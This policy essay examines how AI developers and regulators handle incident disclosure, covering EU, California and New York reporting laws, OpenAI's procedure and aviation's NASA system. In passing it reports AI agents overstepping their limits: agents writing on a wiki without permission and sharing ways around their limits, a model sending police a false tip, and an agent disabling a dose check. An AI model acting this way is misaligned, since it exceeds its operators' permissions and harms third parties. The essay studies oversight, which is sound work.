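The reason for the exclusion is that disclosure exists to let customers, regulators and the public judge a developer. Disclosure is pointless if the developer first removes whatever might make them judge harshly, just as arbitration, as Adams notes, is pointless if each side obeys only the rulings it agrees with.

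Giving harm to the field a small weight wouldn't work as well. If Larkfield counted only a tenth of that harm, $60 million would count as $6 million. But an accident that threatened $600 million of harm would still count as $60 million, so the discount would fail in the worst cases, when people most need to know.

The proposal needs two additions. Larkfield must also leave out its own reputation, or managers will give that as their reason instead. And it may count harm to the field only as a reason to take a precaution. TEPCO's managers counted it as a reason against precautions when they feared that new safety measures would encourage the anti-nuclear movement.

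The proposal's drawback is that Larkfield must disclose even if this leads to a suspension and some of the rival's patients may suffer. Larkfield can try to limit the harm by publishing evidence that the rival's agent is different, but this may not work. Judges face a similar difficulty when their rulings might cause public outrage. Sunstein (2007), in *If People Would Be Outraged by Their Rulings, Should Judges Care?*, sees a case for banning judges from considering outrage at all, since they may predict it badly and become too timid. He still allows exceptions in rare, important cases where ignoring outrage would make a ruling futile or perverse. Developers may deserve exceptions too, but unlike judges, they profit from finding them.

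### Six minutes without a dose check

In the near-miss version of the Larkfield story, the pharmacist notices the disabled dose check before anyone is hurt. Larkfield then considers buying a separate shutdown switch. Like the earlier approval step, the switch is worth its price only if harm to the field counts. Under the proposal, Larkfield may count that harm, so it buys the switch.

Larkfield then has to decide whom to tell. The other eleven hospitals may have lost their dose checks without noticing, rivals may have the same fault, and future customers would want to know. But disclosure could lose Larkfield contracts, prompt legislators to suspend all agents, show an attacker how to disable the check, and lead reporters to pursue the pharmacist. The proposal excludes the lost contracts and the suspension from this decision. The other two risks justify leaving out the technical details and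 the pharmacist's name, but not staying silent. Larkfield should warn the hospitals and the regulator at once and publish a short account.

If the agent had only paused a printer for six minutes, Larkfield would have little reason to publish anything. The proposal wouldn't change that, because it removes one bad reason for staying silent and leaves the other reasons in place.

### When the first account would mislead

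Suppose that Larkfield learned of the near miss only three hours ago. The logs contain some evidence that the fault lies in a component that the rival's agent also uses. Engineers put the chance of this at 30% and expect to know by Friday. If Larkfield announces its suspicion tonight, many hospitals will switch off the rival's agent, and there is a 70% chance that they will have done so unnecessarily.

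Accuracy is a legitimate reason to wait, but a company may also wait because it fears a backlash, and the people deciding may not know which motive is influencing them. They could ask whether they would also wait with good news. Larkfield, for example, could ask whether it would have kept quiet until Friday if it had seen signs in the logs of a fault in the hospital's network. A company that is careful only with unflattering evidence isn't motivated by accuracy. Cruise gave reporters a flattering account within hours of its crash, and the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew had also been favorable to its models.

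Larkfield can also say what happened before it knows why, as Anthropic could have done with the visa forms. It should tell its customers tonight that its agent disabled a dose check, so that they can make sure their own checks are running. It should tell the rival and the regulator about the suspect component, since they can test it, but it has no duty to give newspapers a guess that is probably wrong. Larkfield could announce this policy in advance without defeating it. Customers would hear at once what happened, and the public would hear the cause, or that nobody has found it, by a date named on the first day. Without a fixed date, Larkfield would have a reason to keep investigating after every unwelcome result.

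Even a short, true statement will lead some hospitals to switch off sound products. Larkfield may word the statement to prevent that mistake, but the risk doesn't justify staying silent. An exception like Sunstein's would make sense in an extreme case, where hospitals depended on agents so heavily that switching them all off overnight would kill patients. The regulator should decide whether the exception applies, because the regulator doesn't sell agents. Larkfield would still have to tell the regulator everything that night.

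## What rules would stop concern for the field from suppressing incident reports?

A company that fears a backlash is a poor judge of which incidents to reveal, so lawmakers have begun to make some of those decisions. By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, and New York's law was about to take effect. But these laws apply mainly after someone has been badly hurt, and they let developers decide whether to report most of the incidents of 2026.

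### Three laws and their deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the Act, sets four deadlines that depend on the type of harm. The Next Web mentions deadlines of 5 and 15 days, while a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gives a range of 2 to 15 days.

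California's SB 53 covers developers of *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act defines a reportable incident the same way SB 53 does.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
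| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
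| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company like Larkfield, which built its agent on someone else's model, would have no duty to report under the law, even after two overdoses.

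Neither the EU nor California publishes the reports. California exempts them from public records requests, though officials may share them with legislators and federal agencies. From 2027, officials must also publish a yearly summary without company names. The EU reports are more detailed. A developer that has signed the EU code must explain the chain of events and the root cause, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires little more than a date and a short description.

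### The German wiki under each law

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents had filled an abandoned German website with messages. Nobody died or fell ill, and a few hours of cleaning up is hardly serious harm to property. The only category in the EU code that might apply is cybersecurity breaches. Olejnik argued that the agents' tampering was a hacking attempt, which OpenAI would have had to report within five days. OpenAI argued that it was only odd behaviour by a model, for which the code set no deadline.

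California's four categories are narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through them for the Hugging Face breach. Three require actual harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage

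The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer. It requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might count as deception outside such a test, but that the catastrophe condition would be the hardest to meet.

The wiki case is weaker on every point except one, which is that the test wasn't designed to provoke the messages. The agents did share ways around their limits, but they did so on a public website, so it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI. Messages on a dormant wiki are also far from a catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference.

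Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive, when reports are meant to help find that out. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous areas, or expose a failure of safety or security, and the wiki would qualify under this rule.

The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition. According to the governance framework OpenAI published in May, its staff investigate an incident and then analyse whether any law requires a report. Outsiders don't see the incidents OpenAI decides not to report. Companies in other industries have exploited vague or narrow definitions. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report breaches. Companies there failed to report thefts even when the thief had also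 taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Deadlines also don't prevent late detection. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police its false murder tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned of the problem in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained of a delay of about two months. Yet Anthropic would probably have met a 15-day deadline, because the deadline would have run only from when it noticed. Rules therefore also need to require developers to look for incidents. The EU code has a modest version of this requirement, under which developers must watch news stories and incident databases and give outsiders a way to report problems.

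### OpenAI's six and twelve days

After the wiki story, OpenAI set its own rules for incidents that the law doesn't cover. It announced them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

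- "ready for disclosure", with publication within six business days
- "minor investigation", with publication within 12 business days
- "larger investigation", which takes longer and has no fixed limit

Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but lose the argument can appeal to senior leadership. The company says it favours openness when it isn't sure how much an incident matters.

This is a real improvement because an engineer no longer has to persuade a press office that an incident is worth mentioning. But the slow track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties, and the wiki case was one of these. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it doesn't have to, and it can delay details for legal or security reasons. The new rules would therefore have allowed it to keep quiet about the wiki for as long as it did.

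The appeal also stays inside the company, so if Reuters' sources are right about the wiki, an employee who objected would have been appealing to the people who had decided to keep quiet. OpenAI can change or drop the procedure at any time. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes the procedure will inform shared standards and regulations.

### Washington's demand for reports

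In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately. Its statement named no penalty for companies that refuse, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than California's. According to Hoefer, it covers any case in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The wiki case would very probably count, because the agents had no permission to write on the wiki. The guidance also covers near misses and asks developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

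So the definition that fits the wiki best is in a document that no company has to follow. OpenAI says it wants Congress to pass binding rules, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which it published five days after the wiki story, calls for mandatory national safety requirements. The government could also write the broader definition into its contracts with AI companies, which would not need a new law.

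Who receives the reports also matters. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the federal AI centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A politician may want to bury a report that embarrasses an important industry, or leak one about a company he dislikes. Either possibility would make developers and their employees less willing to write candidly.

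### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots didn't trust the FAA because it could take away their licences, so the FAA had NASA, the space agency, run the system. NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others write to NASA about mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names, warns airlines and officials about urgent dangers, and puts reports in a public database. It has received more than two million reports since 1975.

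A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days gets something in return. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection has strict limits:

- The violation must have been unintentional.
- It must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.
- The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

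Even then, the FAA can record the violation. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system therefore protects ordinary people who admit a near miss, but not reckless pilots.

The system is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models, and their employees mostly have no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

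### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine dangerous industries and sorted the systems' features into seven dimensions. Those dimensions make it easier to see how aviation's system differs from the arrangements for AI.

| Dimension | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's procedure | Aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Accountability and learning | Learning | Learning |
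| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public to a state office | Employees to safety teams, then OpenAI to the public | Aviation workers to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Misalignment | Safety |
| How far the harm has gone | Mostly actual harm | No harm needed | Mostly near misses and hazards |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The state knows the company; the public doesn't | OpenAI is named | NASA removes names |
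| What happens next | Officials may share reports and publish a yearly summary | OpenAI publishes an account | NASA issues warnings and publishes reports |

Wei and Heim found that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Most of the industries therefore run several systems. For AI, it would be sensible to require reports of actual harm and serious loss of control that name the company, and to let employees report near misses confidentially to a separate body.

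A confidential report removes most of the company's reason to fear a backlash, but a regulator can then keep the incident from the public, as the FDA may have done after the third Sarepta death. A rule could keep the first report confidential but require the basic facts to be published by a fixed date, even if the investigation is unfinished.

Anonymity would also work less well than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report to NASA, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If an official summary mentioned agents that had taken over a foreign wiki, most people in the industry could guess which company's agents they were. Removing names would therefore protect the employee who reported the incident better than it would protect the company.

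### Taking the decision away from the press office

At Cruise, the head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and the company left its misleading statement uncorrected. A rule could give such decisions to a senior safety employee, who would have to write down the reasons for any decision to stay silent. Lawyers would still check any report, since filing a false one can be a crime, but they couldn't veto it.

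This would have a limited effect. Safety employees often own shares in the company, and at TEPCO people well outside the press office feared anti-nuclear movements. The written reasons may matter more than the choice of person, because "this would damage confidence in AI" looks much worse in writing than it sounds in conversation, and an investigator can read it later.

Someone outside the company could also review its decisions. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that AI developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and review members' incidents. American nuclear companies have a similar insurer alongside INPO, and their experience suggests that members would learn a lot from one another. But companies that share an insurer also share a reputation, so the other members would have the same reason as the responsible company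 to keep an incident from the public.

A reviewer with no stake in the industry would be better placed to decide what the public hears. The reviewer should look mainly at incidents the company decided not to report, but wouldn't need to read them all. Suppose a company leaves 200 incidents unreported in a year and should have reported ten of them. A reviewer who picks 40 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Expecting an outsider to read its records can also lead a company to check them more carefully. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR.

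### Protecting the employee who speaks up

When a company hides an incident, the regulator may learn of it only from an employee. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also give employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

The protection has the same gap as the duty to report. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a substantial danger linked to catastrophe. An engineer who came across thousands of messages on a German wiki might meet neither condition. Extending the protection to anyone who reports a loss of control would fix this.

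Some of the remaining protection comes from company policy. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline for employees since April 2024. The company bans retaliation and recognises its employees' right to contact government agencies. Its January 2026 policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so an employee who gets no answer from an agency cannot then go to the press without risking their job.

AIWI, a group that advises AI employees, cites research that people who raised concerns internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that an internal channel isn't enough, though it doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most employees probably go to a manager first. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* points to a federal bill, introduced in May 2025, that would specifically protect disclosures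 about AI safety. A law also needs an agency that can keep a whistleblower's name confidential. Japan's nuclear regulator gave TEPCO the name of the man who had exposed cracks the company had hidden.

### How large a fine, and how large a discount?

California's fine is too small to change the decision of a company that fears a serious backlash. In the earlier example, disclosure cost $60 million, and hiding the incident cost $150 million if it came out, which had a 35% chance of happening. Suppose that a report to the state would become public. With a fine of $1 million for failing to report, the expected cost of hiding rises from $52.5 million to

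0.35 × (150 + 1) = $52.85 million.

The company still hides the incident. The fine would have to exceed about $21 million to make it report. The EU's maximum is large enough, since 3% of a $10 billion turnover is $300 million. But raising the chance of discovery from 35% to just over 40% would also be enough, even without a fine. Whistleblowers and outside reviewers may therefore do more than a tougher penalty. And if the report stays confidential, the company avoids most of the $60 million loss, so even a small fine might persuade it to report.

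The other approach is to treat companies more leniently if they report incidents promptly. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Under Kaplow and Shavell's argument, liability should be reduced just enough to make reporting worthwhile for the company.

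Regulators can be lenient without leaving victims uncompensated if the government reduces its own fines but still lets injured people sue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a government liability shield for AI developers in September, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, and this approach would not create one.

### Lawsuits, floods of reports and security

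Lawsuits still give companies a reason to write as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff can learn from a candid report what failed and when the engineers knew. Wei and Heim mention a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. But a law that made everything about an incident secret would leave patients like Larkfield's unable to prove their case.

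American law bars lawyers in a lawsuit for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, but lets them use the facts its investigators collect. An AI law could make a similar compromise by protecting a developer's analysis of what went wrong while leaving its logs available to the court. It would also have to require developers to keep those logs, because companies that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records.

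Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI developers had to send a full report on every agent that ignored an instruction, officials might overlook a serious case. Officials could instead ask for immediate notice of serious cases and a monthly count of the rest, much as NHTSA does with crashes. A sudden rise in the count would help them decide where to look.

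Duplicate reporting is a related danger. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, across 22 agencies. A frontier developer may soon have to report the same event to the European Union, California, New York and the White House, each with its own form and deadline. A shared form would leave engineers more time for repairs.

Security is the strongest reason to keep some details from the public. A report on how an agent escaped its test environment could help an attacker, or another agent, do the same, and a government database of such reports would be an attractive target. Officials can limit the risk by storing technical details separately and publishing them only after the affected companies have fixed the weakness, but they should not delay the warning itself. Helmut Leitner, who hosted the German wiki, needed to know that OpenAI's agents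 were writing on his sites and which weakness let them in, but not how the agents worked.
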